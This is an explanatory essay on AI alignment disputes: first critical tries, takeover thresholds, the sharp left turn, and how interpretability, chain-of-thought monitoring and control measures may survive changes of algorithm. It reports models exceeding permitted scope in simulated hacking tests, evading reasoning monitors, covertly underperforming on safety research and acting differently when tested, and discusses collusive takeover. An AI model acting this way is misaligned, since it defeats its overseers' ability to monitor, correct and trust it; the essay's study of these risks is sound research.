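Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, tries to clarify the dispute in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He notes that any action is a critical try if it would be disastrous were some assumption false. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the water is poisoned, but nobody worries about this because it almost certainly isn't. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have practised where less is at stake, in conditions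 similar enough to the real ones to make them fairly confident. Carlsmith thinks much of the concern about AI comes from a separate claim, that no such practice will be similar enough.

If that is the real disagreement, it is about how much will carry over from weaker systems to dangerous ones. One commenter describes it this way and argues that nothing in *Irretrievability* could determine the amount. Another defends Yudkowsky with an analogy. Alice asks whether they have sold enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob replies that selling paintings brings in money, which doesn't answer her question. Both comments seem right. Yudkowsky could be right even though researchers can learn from experiments, but stories about lost space probes don't show how much they will learn.

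### Does there have to be a critical try?

Carlsmith also asks whether people could build superhuman systems without reaching the threshold. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tried. He distinguishes four situations in which AI systems would have this advantage.

| Who could disempower humanity | Prospects for preventing this |
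|---|---|
| One system acting alone | People could keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several systems acting together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others, though they could try to prevent coordination |
| Several systems seeking power separately within a short time | Harder still, because the systems don't need to coordinate |
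| Several systems seeking power separately over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with one case before the next |

Each defence may require more AI. To stop a superintelligent hacker, a government might need a superintelligent defender, and to supervise an assistant whose work nobody understands, a company might need another system that does understand it. All of these systems together could then take over, even though no single one could. Carlsmith thinks some group of systems will probably be able to do this eventually if development continues unabated. Even without a joint plan, a war or one system's visible attempt to take power might give many others a reason to act at about the same time.

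Some proposals would have superintelligences police each other. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would get only one try at that arrangement too. This is true, but the arrangement would fail only if several systems all failed, which could make disaster much less likely. If five systems each had a 10 per cent chance of joining a takeover, and their choices were independent, the probability that all five would join would be one in 100,000. If they were copies of one trained model in similar circumstances, the probability could be close to 10 per cent. If different companies had trained them, it would be somewhere in between, because a shared learning algorithm and similar data would make them more likely to have the same flaw.

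In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith therefore describes an approach to alignment that depends on controlling both the systems' motivations and their options. Limiting what a system could do if it turned against people makes it less important that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour afterwards.

### The sharp left turn

The threshold argument doesn't settle whether a system's aims would fail at the critical moment. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares gave a reason to expect that they would. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when systems start to work really well far outside their training environments, in ways that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expects their alignment not to generalise along with their abilities.

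His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and this gave them hunger and a sex drive but no concept of genetic fitness. This worked well while apes had few options. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms instead of trying to spread their genes as widely as possible.

In a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Yudkowsky explains why a system's abilities might carry over to new environments when its good behaviour doesn't. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, and training can correct whatever produced the belief. This works in any environment, because the facts contradict the error everywhere. But nothing comparable corrects an aim that leads to good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model that aims to help people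 and a model that aims to look helpful will earn the same reward as long as the judges can't tell the difference.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. As Byrnes summarises the argument, humans became more capable than other animals because they could pass on far more of what they learned. Language models already have this advantage because they learn from large amounts of human knowledge, so Pope sees no reason to expect a second jump of the same kind.

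The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that good aims should generalise further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what people want than to work out how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. People could therefore give a system preferences about things that neither they nor the system can yet do.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace question whether evolution failed at all. They argue that humans haven't gone extinct, that most people are still motivated to have children, and that their descendants might one day settle other planets. Byrnes thinks nobody can settle this, because evolution had no intentions to compare with the result. He adds that if people explicitly wanted to spread their genes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

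Millidge seems right about what a system can know. In support, a commenter on Byrnes's essay cites users who report that Anthropic's Claude understood what they meant even when their prompts were vague and full of mistakes. But Soares and Yudkowsky never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people. Yudkowsky writes that the problem is a system's preferences, not its understanding. A con artist also needs to know what people want. To answer Yudkowsky, Millidge has to show that training makes a system care about human preferences, and that it will keep caring when its options change.

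### Byrnes and learning without supervision

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for how developers will train AGI. But he thinks Pope considered only one of the three things that make knowledge grow: generating and sharing ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building further ideas on those. Language models already do the first. Byrnes thinks the danger comes with systems that do all three without people.

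A group of mathematicians could spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, despite having no new data. AI systems can do something similar with a proof checker, but there is no equivalent checker for law, military strategy or business. People make progress in those fields partly by judging whether an idea makes sense, and their judgement improves with practice.

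To show why this matters for behaviour, Byrnes imagines a designer, Ev, who built the first humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to leave many descendants. She gave them a learning algorithm and a set of drives, such as a taste for sugar and an interest in new surroundings, and tried them out in Africa, where they did well. She left them alone until 2025, when she returned to find ice cream, video games, contraceptives and drugs that suppress appetite. Human brains had hardly changed, but people had created these new options themselves, by learning. No trial in prehistoric Africa could have shown Ev what they would choose.

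In reply to a commenter, Byrnes says he uses "sharp left turn" to mean the transition from systems that can't learn in this open-ended way to systems that can. He distinguishes it from growth in compute and from AI systems doing the kind of research that people now do to improve language models. He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he also expects people to waste that time.

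Continual learning matters to this dispute because it can make test results out of date. A system that keeps learning may, after a year of work, have concepts and options that it lacked when researchers tested it. A frozen model is still the one they tested, even if its circumstances are new.

When Byrnes wrote the essay, he said no publicly available model could do all three things to any significant degree. The mathematical results of 2026 don't clearly contradict him, because a proof checker did much of the selecting and a frozen model can't build on its own results without stored notes or retraining. He also says the dispute is untested and that observing today's language models can't resolve it, because they come before the transition.

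Byrnes considers several reasons for optimism. People could stay involved in every step, as they mostly do now, and revise their instructions whenever the system discovers something. He doubts this will last once systems can do the whole job alone. A system's good motives could also survive no matter how much it learns, a possibility he calls "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". Developers also have tools that Ev lacked. He doesn't think tests before release can give high confidence, but he takes supervision during use more seriously, because Ev was absent for 100,000 years and people can watch their systems far more closely. Overall, he leans towards pessimism but says he is unsure.

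### Many small steps

*A non-review* predicts a long sequence of models rather than a single threshold, with each model somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. Researchers would only have to get from each model to the next, not jump from today's assistants straight to a superintelligence.

In the reviewer's version of the Bob story, there are many Bobs. One does an intern's work, a later one does a junior employee's, and others manage teams, then run a town and a province. Disaster could come without warning only if all of them hid their real intentions perfectly while not yet being perfect at anything else, which the reviewer finds very unlikely. People might ignore the warnings, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

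A small calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a series of systems has harmful aims, and that systems with such aims would have 1,000 separate occasions on which they might reveal them. Suppose also that systems with good aims never appear to have harmful ones.

| Chance of staying hidden on each occasion | Chance of staying hidden on all 1,000 | Chance of harmful aims after a clean record |
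|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 0.004% | about 0.001% |
| 99.9% | about 37% | about 8% |
| 99.99% | about 90% | about 18% |

A long clean record is excellent evidence against harmful aims if systems with such aims make even occasional mistakes, but almost no evidence if they are very good at staying hidden. The calculation also assumes that the occasions are independent and that there is something to hide. A commenter points out that a system might decide not to think about taking over because it can't win yet. It would then have no plan for researchers to find, and its record would stay clean without any effort.

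Another commenter on the same essay describes a case in which small steps don't help. Suppose systems above capability level X can reliably wait without being detected, but can't take over until they reach a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study harmful aims only in systems below X, yet their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they caught might also be unrepresentative, because a system that is bad at hiding its aims may differ in important ways from one that is good at it. The commenter still expects researchers to be able to study the problem in advance, but worries that they could be very rushed if AI systems sped up AI research, and could have few capable systems to study because each is expensive to train.

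A weaker system might also attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success if it expected a stronger system to replace it, and the attempt would be a clear warning. But as a participant in the discussion notes, a system that is 95 per cent sure of winning would still be in a new situation, with a much stronger reason to act.

The reviewer's argument that researchers can learn which alignment methods scale explicitly assumes that the dangerous systems will be "scaled up version[s] of current models". If a superintelligence requires a completely different approach, the reviewer concludes that it is probably further away than people think and that work on the current paradigm is less risky. That conclusion is reasonable for language models, but it offers little reassurance about the different approach. A new learning algorithm would start a new sequence of models, with few or no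 earlier members for researchers to learn from. If Byrnes is right that such a method could go from its first impressive result to superintelligence within two years, the sequence might be very short.

Google DeepMind's plan to test its safety measures on each generation of models also works only if consecutive generations are similar enough for the lessons from one to apply to the next.

### The conduct of current models

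Developers already have a lot of control over how their models behave. *A non-review* argues that hundreds of millions of people wouldn't use these systems without that control, and that companies can shape a model more precisely than parents can shape a child. ChatGPT sometimes gives a wrong answer, but it still does the kind of work its developers intended.

The reviewer asked what evidence from current systems would change the critics' minds. One commenter answered that models should almost never fail at safety-related tasks within their abilities. They should almost never refuse a harmless request, delete a whole codebase or lie in their written reasoning. The commenter objected that developers promise to control far more powerful systems before they have managed to control weaker ones. Another participant warned against treating a falling failure rate as progress, and a third said that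 developers patch individual failures without addressing the underlying cause.

A low failure rate is also hard to establish. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that rate would pass them all about 5 per cent of the time. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be three in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million similar tasks a day would fail about 30,000 times a day. More tests would lower this limit, but only for tasks like those in the tests. Yudkowsky makes this point about space probes, arguing that statistical guarantees don't apply when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of testing.

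Behaviour can also get worse with scale even if the learning algorithm stays the same. A commenter notes that a model often looks good when it is trained only lightly towards some measure of success, and that heavier training can easily overshoot. For example, if human judges slightly prefer confident answers, a little training might make a model clearer, but a lot might make it confidently wrong. The reviewer accepts that this can happen but expects researchers to notice. In this example they probably would if somebody checked the answers, but they might not if the answers were too difficult to check.

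It also matters whether failures are erratic or systematic. Erratic failures differ from run to run, so comparing several runs will expose many of them, whereas systematic failures recur on every run. The threshold argument is mainly about systematic failures, because taking power from people who resist would require many steps towards one end, although an erratic system that ran a power grid could also do great harm. A single failure rate counts both kinds together. If a more capable model failed half as often but most of its remaining failures served the same unwanted aim, it would be more dangerous despite its lower failure rate.

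Safety researchers have found that some current models behave differently when they seem to recognise a test. This makes it more plausible that a system's behaviour may depend on whether anyone can stop or correct it, though it doesn't show that these models have harmful aims. Visible failures in current models also count against the idea that people will get no warning at all, but they don't show that every serious flaw will be visible, since researchers can only count the flaws they have found.

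No experiment on a correctable system can directly show what a system would do once nobody could correct it. Researchers can make experiments closer to that situation, and they can limit how much power any one system has. Results also carry over better between similar systems. Years of good behaviour from a frozen language model are fairly good evidence about a slightly larger one with the same training, but much weaker evidence about a system that learns continually by a different algorithm.

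## Which findings about current systems would survive a change of algorithm?

A finding about today's language models will apply to a later system only if that system shares whatever the finding depends on. Safety findings differ a lot in this respect:

- Some depend on the transformer. An example is an explanation of how particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens, combine to copy a name.
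- Some depend on neural networks trained by gradient descent. Features, the patterns of internal activity that interpretability tools pick out, probably belong here.
- Some hold for any system optimised on an imperfect measure. Such a system may exploit errors in the measure, and its aims may come apart from its designers' aims in new situations.
- Some depend only on institutions. They concern independent evaluation, incident reporting and security.

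The more general findings should last longer, but they are less detailed. A researcher who knows only that an AI learned from an imperfect score can expect it to exploit the score somewhere, but doesn't know where, or what to look for inside the system. It is often unclear whether a finding is general until somebody tests it on a different kind of system.

### Interpretability tools on other networks

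Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity, and they developed most of their current tools on transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these tools on Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent networks. Like an LSTM, these networks carry forward a fixed-size summary, called the state, instead of looking back at every earlier token.

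Researchers can steer a model's behaviour by averaging its internal activity over answers that show the behaviour, subtracting the average over answers that don't, and adding some multiple of the difference while the model is answering. Paulo and colleagues did this for seven behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and resistance to being changed. They compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and steering had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either. In a larger pair of models, steering affected RWKV less than the transformer for some behaviours, but more consistently.

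Recurrent networks also allowed a new kind of steering, in which researchers added a vector to the state. When they added the difference between "use French" and "write in English", RWKV responded in French to an English request for a story about dogs.

The tuned lens translates the activity at each layer of a model into a prediction of the next token. In transformers, these predictions improve from layer to layer, and Paulo and colleagues found the same in three sizes of Mamba and in RWKV.

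Their last experiment is the most relevant to safety. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity, on easy questions with Alice. On hard questions with Bob, the better probes still distinguished true answers from false ones, although the model gave false answers. Given one true and one false statement, such a probe would rank the true one higher more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

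These tools worked without attention because they rely on a structure that transformers and modern recurrent networks share. Both pass a running list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds an update to it. A network without this structure would be a harder test of the tools.

### Do different networks learn the same features?

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for more meaningful units. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the original network's activity from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba, which had 130 million parameters, and on Pythia, a transformer with 160 million. Both models had learned from the same text.

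They recorded how active each feature was on a million tokens. For every Pythia feature i, they then looked for the Mamba feature j with the most similar record:

match(i) = maxⱼ corr(aᵢ, bⱼ).

Here a and b are the two records, and corr is their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. The average match was 0.74. For comparison, Wang, Ge and colleagues also matched Pythia with a second Pythia that had started from different random parameters, and got 0.76. Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia matched at only 0.81. So 0.19 of the 0.26 shortfall from a perfect match was present even within one model, and changing the architecture lowered the match by only about 0.02 more than changing the random starting parameters did.

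More than 30 per cent of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95, but most of these were simple, such as a feature that responds to a punctuation mark. Most complex features had matches between 0.3 and 0.8. A safety researcher looking for something like deception needs the complex features, so the average probably makes transfer look easier than it would be in practice. But complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so a new architecture may not be the main obstacle.

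Some circuits, the combinations of parts that carry out a computation, have counterparts too. If a text has mentioned Harry Potter and now reads "Harry", an induction circuit predicts "Potter". Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba's induction circuit has a similar structure to the transformer's, except that Mamba often stores information about a token at the next token's position. A researcher who knew the transformer's circuit would therefore have a good idea what to look for in Mamba.

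These experiments changed the architecture but almost nothing else. All the networks were small by current standards and were trained by gradient descent to predict human text. The results are therefore much better evidence that these tools would work on a Mamba-like successor than that they would work on a system trained from reward and never on text.

Even modest design changes can make a research tool harder to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another to see its effects. In a mixture-of-experts model, the copied activity can change which experts the later layers select, making it hard to separate the effect of the activity from the effect of using different experts. The survey also lists open questions about recurrent networks, including how they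 store information in their state and how to trace causes from one state update to the next.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Different networks might learn similar features because they are all modelling the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations (the lists of numbers they use internally to stand for inputs) become more alike, even if the models differ in architecture and training data. On this view, a model trained only on images and one trained only on text approach a shared statistical model of reality.

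If the convergence hypothesis extended to every capable learner, that would be good news for interpretability, because a superintelligence would represent the world in a familiar way even if it used a different algorithm. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and includes the human brain among the systems that converge. It adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging towards.

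Each network arranges its numbers in its own way, so researchers can't compare them directly, but they can check whether two networks place the same items close together. Suppose there are 1,000 captioned photographs, one of which shows a harbour. A researcher finds the ten photographs that a vision model places closest to the harbour photograph and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in every hundred, so if these two share five out of ten, they organise the scenes in a similar way. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items, not just the closest ones.

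Gröger and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score as more similar by chance, partly because researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, which destroys any real correspondence, and measured how much similarity was left.

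According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), CKA and similar measures largely stopped rising with model size after the correction. Neighbour overlap still rose. Larger models increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this more limited agreement Aristotelian.

But the correction may remove a real trend. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that calibrating a maximum over layers can make the trend disappear, so they regard convergence of the whole pattern as an open question.

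*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) limits the hypothesis in another way. It found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters had similar internal representations mainly in the layers that process the input, before those that produce the answer. The paper compares this to mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike across species while their brain systems for planning and movement differ greatly. The models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, so training reduced the similarity, and shared architecture accounts for part of it.

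If two networks represent the same items as neighbours, that could help safety researchers recognise the concepts in an unfamiliar network. It would help less with moving a steering vector or a probe from one network to another, which also requires directions and distances to correspond. Even if representations converged fully, researchers would still have to find out separately what a new system was trying to do, because two systems can represent deception in the same way while only one of them deceives people.

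### Optimisation on an imperfect measure

Suppose a company scores plans with a program that has a bug. One plan in a million exploits the bug, gets the highest possible score and achieves nothing. A search through 100 random plans has about a 0.01 per cent chance of including one of these. A search through ten million almost certainly includes one, and selects it because nothing scores higher. The calculation is the same whether gradient descent, an evolutionary algorithm or a committee does the searching.

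Current models sometimes exploit flaws in how they are scored instead of doing the intended task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. This is a reason to expect it in any system that optimises hard for a flawed score, including a brain-like one that learns from reward. A better algorithm might make it worse by searching more thoroughly. Fixing a flaw in the score would help with any algorithm, although a stronger search might find another.

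Much the same applies to aims that earn equal reward in training but lead to different behavior in new situations, because no learning algorithm can use the reward to choose between them. Which aim a system learns presumably depends at least partly on the algorithm, the data and the order of training. Bad outcomes would therefore still be possible with a new algorithm, but we couldn't assume they would be as frequent as those measured in current systems.

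How often models show a behaviour can change quickly even without a new paradigm, as tests of OpenAI's models show. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models simulated hacking tasks and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the permitted scope. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Astra often acknowledged the scope limits while reasoning, then exceeded them anyway. It did this much less often when the researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope.

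This may be a case of a model that learned to value finishing a task over staying within its limits, though the tests don't establish the cause. The figure for Sol would have been a poor forecast for Astra, and neither figure would help much in predicting the behavior of a system that learned by a different algorithm. The general lesson that a capable agent may reach its target by a route its overseers didn't want is more likely to survive a change of algorithm.

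### What institutions can find out and enforce

AISI's test required a simulated network and a model that could use tools to act in it, so it would also work on an agent without attention heads. Many security measures are similarly general. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of Astra during development, encryption of its saved copies, and an alignment evaluation that it had to pass before anyone at the company could use it. Encryption protects a file of parameters no matter which algorithm produced them.

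Some institutional rules still depend on assumptions about the algorithm. Requiring an evaluation before a system's first use makes sense if training then stops. If the system kept learning, the company would have to repeat the evaluation, and someone would have to decide how often. Encrypting the parameters helps most when they are expensive to reproduce. If Byrnes is right that one gaming processor could train a brain-like AGI, protecting the description of the method would matter more than protecting any trained copy.

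Outside evaluators also rely on people inside the company they are evaluating. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face that July. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that the remaining staff can't easily tell which account is true. If they became reluctant to talk to evaluators, independent oversight would suffer whatever learning algorithm the company used.

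The Hugging Face investigation also depended on the models' written reasoning. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, believes that reading it was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

### Reading a model's reasoning

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, so on a hard problem it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Because the model needs this text to solve the problem, people and other AI systems can read it to see what the model is planning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

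Monitoring a model by reading the notes it writes as it reasons is fragile because it depends on several details of how current models are built and trained. The model must need the notes, write them in ordinary language, which it learned by imitating people, and not learn to leave out whatever would alarm a reader. A developer could change any of these conditions without giving up transformers or gradient descent.

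Even in current models, written reasoning is an incomplete record of what influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open models whose answers had been influenced by misleading hints. In 11.8 per cent of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. The reasoning was still much more informative than the answer, since a monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4 per cent of the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence.

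OpenAI's assessment of how easily its models' reasoning can be monitored changed within months. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, reported researchers' worries that changes in training, data or scale might make reasoning harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, it reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to alter reasoning of around 1,000 tokens in some way, it succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to Financial Express. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands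 to its tools.

The trend continued in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. But problems have also appeared without instructions to evade. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra doing worse work on safety research. In most of these sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the problem. One researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

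### Thinking without words

Some of the concern about Astra was about its architecture. Days before its release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Kahn reports that in some studies, looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to try them.

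Looping lets a model do more of its thinking in internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese when people can't read them. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He accepted that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

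Depth is probably a better guide than whether a model loops. If a model has L layers and runs them T times, each token passes through L × T layers. Raschka cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model without loops. Looping does make depth easier to add, though, because it requires no extra parameters, and some critics worried less about Astra than about companies going further once the technique became normal.

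Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested how depth affects Ouro, a family of small open models that can run with different numbers of loops. In five of the eight tasks, they put the correct answer into the prompt as the user's guess, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned relying on the guess.

The score corrects for questions the model could have answered without the guess. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of its attempts right without the guess and 80 per cent with it, so the guess accounts for half of its successes in the second case. If a monitor detects the model relying on the guess in 30 per cent of those successes, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent.

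When the researchers told the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, to hide what it was relying on, more loops made it harder to monitor on three tasks:

| Task | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores hardly changed on the other five tasks. Looped models also weren't systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth, though that comparison is rougher because the models were trained differently. The results suggest that extra depth can hide reasoning on some tasks, and they are consistent with Pachocki's view that looping isn't a problem in itself.

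He and his colleagues later published evidence on the other causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). They found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its reasoning. They call these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models "will become harder to monitor" through their chain of thought. If so, chain-of-thought monitoring could stop working even if the learning algorithm never changed.

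Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because developers had trained the model against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. It is uncertain whether this would work on a model as capable as Astra, and it can't help with a model that has no written reasoning.

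Some research models pass internal states from step to step instead of words. Researchers can apply probes to these states or train a decoder to translate them into text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) says it is unclear how much of the lost ability to monitor the model's reasoning these methods recover. A translation can also read well but be wrong, and the error is hard to notice because there is no original text to check it against.

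### The likely fate of each method

In the table below, a "new architecture" means a different network trained in much the same way on human text. Results from Mamba, RWKV and Ouro support some of its entries. The entries for continual learning and brain-like learners are judgements based on what each method assumes, not on direct tests.

| Method or finding | What it assumes | New architecture (partly tested) | Continual learning (judgement) | Brain-like learner (judgement) |
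|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of attention circuits | The model has attention heads | Researchers must redo them, though some circuits have counterparts | Maps go out of date as the parameters change | Probably useless in detail |
| Sparse autoencoders | A short list of active features describes the network's activity | Likely to work after retraining; complex features are harder to match | Need regular retraining | Uncertain; the features may be unfamiliar |
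| Probes and steering | Simple directions in the activity correspond to concepts | Likely to work, with varying strength | May drift; need frequent checks | Possible, if researchers can record the activity and label examples |
| Reading written reasoning | The model needs to write its reasoning, in words people understand | Gets weaker as more computation happens between words | Likely to get weaker as lessons move from notes into parameters | Likely to fail unless designers make the system report its thoughts |
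| Behavioural tests before release | The system in use is the one that researchers tested | The tests still work, but old results don't carry over | Results expire as the system learns | Results may expire very quickly |
| Warnings about reward hacking | The system optimises an imperfect measure | Hold | Hold, with new chances to exploit errors during use | Hold if it learns from reward |
| Independent evaluation and incident reporting | Evaluators have access, and staff can talk to them | Hold | Hold, but evaluators must return regularly | Hold if anyone knows who is building it |
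| Protection of the parameters | Copying a system is much easier than training one | Holds | Holds, but every copy in use needs protection | Much weaker if training is cheap and the method is public |

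## How should researchers divide their effort under this uncertainty?

Safety researchers have to choose projects before anyone knows which learning algorithm will produce a superintelligence. Many study current models, since those are the only ones they can run experiments on. Others work on theory or on the brain, because they expect a new algorithm to make many of those experiments irrelevant. Researchers may also be able to leave the later problems to AI systems that can do research.

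### Safety work in the age of horses

A blog post on the "paradigmatic gap" compared AI safety to city transport. When cities relied on horses, an engineer who wanted healthier streets might have worked on removing manure and carcasses. Cars made that work pointless and brought new problems, such as air pollution.

Victoria Krakovna answered this comparison in 2018 in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, which describes a session she ran with Jan Leike, another safety researcher. She pointed out that the same engineer could have invented brakes and stop lights to prevent carriage collisions, or seat belts to protect passengers, and cars would have needed all of these. Leike suggested imagining super-fast horses, which might have led the engineer to think of highways without pedestrians. Other worries, such as the effect of high speeds on the human body, would have turned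 out to be unfounded, but Krakovna considers that acceptable for the sake of preparing early.

She chose her examples with hindsight, though. An engineer of the time couldn't have known that collisions would remain a problem and manure would not. The knowledge that carried over was also fairly general. A carriage's brakes wouldn't stop a car, but knowing that vehicles need brakes helps a car's designers.

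Krakovna and Leike went through a list of assumptions behind machine learning and quickly rated each for how much safety work relied on it and how likely it was to hold for general AI. They thought safety work relied strongly on reinforcement learning, which they defined broadly as an agent acting in an environment and receiving a reward signal. They would have been very surprised if general AI didn't fit that description. They also thought much of the work on designing good objectives didn't depend on gradient descent.

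These ratings have held up fairly well, but they were too general to predict the rise of language-model pretraining. Someone who studied reward design in 2018 would still recognise the problem today, though in very different systems.

### Working on the case at hand

Christiano thought that even a modest chance of prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without new insights, justified studying it. He disagreed that researchers must know more about what powerful AI will look like before they can do useful work, because if prosaic AGI is possible, they may already know roughly what problem they will face. Waiting might not help, since building such a system wouldn't necessarily teach them anything that made alignment easier. If they can't make progress on this case now, they should want to find that out early.

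Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they prefer measures that fit into the present training process and could be adopted quickly by a company. They acknowledge that other approaches could provide stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that those approaches will be ready in time. Their priorities therefore depend on a narrower assumption than their broad definition of the current paradigm, because they focus on abilities that foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs) acquire through gradient descent.

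One plan would first try to train an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people judge its outputs. In case that fails, the plan would also treat the model like an employee who might be working against the company, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. The access restrictions assume little about how a system learns, so researchers can work on such measures to hedge against a change of algorithm while still working with current models.

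### Do current models provide relevant data?

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that the systems people fear could, like humans, plot quietly towards an outcome and overcome opposition. Some researchers had found no sign of this in language models and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. Ruthenis accepts the finding but concludes that language models aren't the kind of system people fear. He compares studying them to learn about AGI with studying gorilla neurology to learn how to win philosophical debates against humans.

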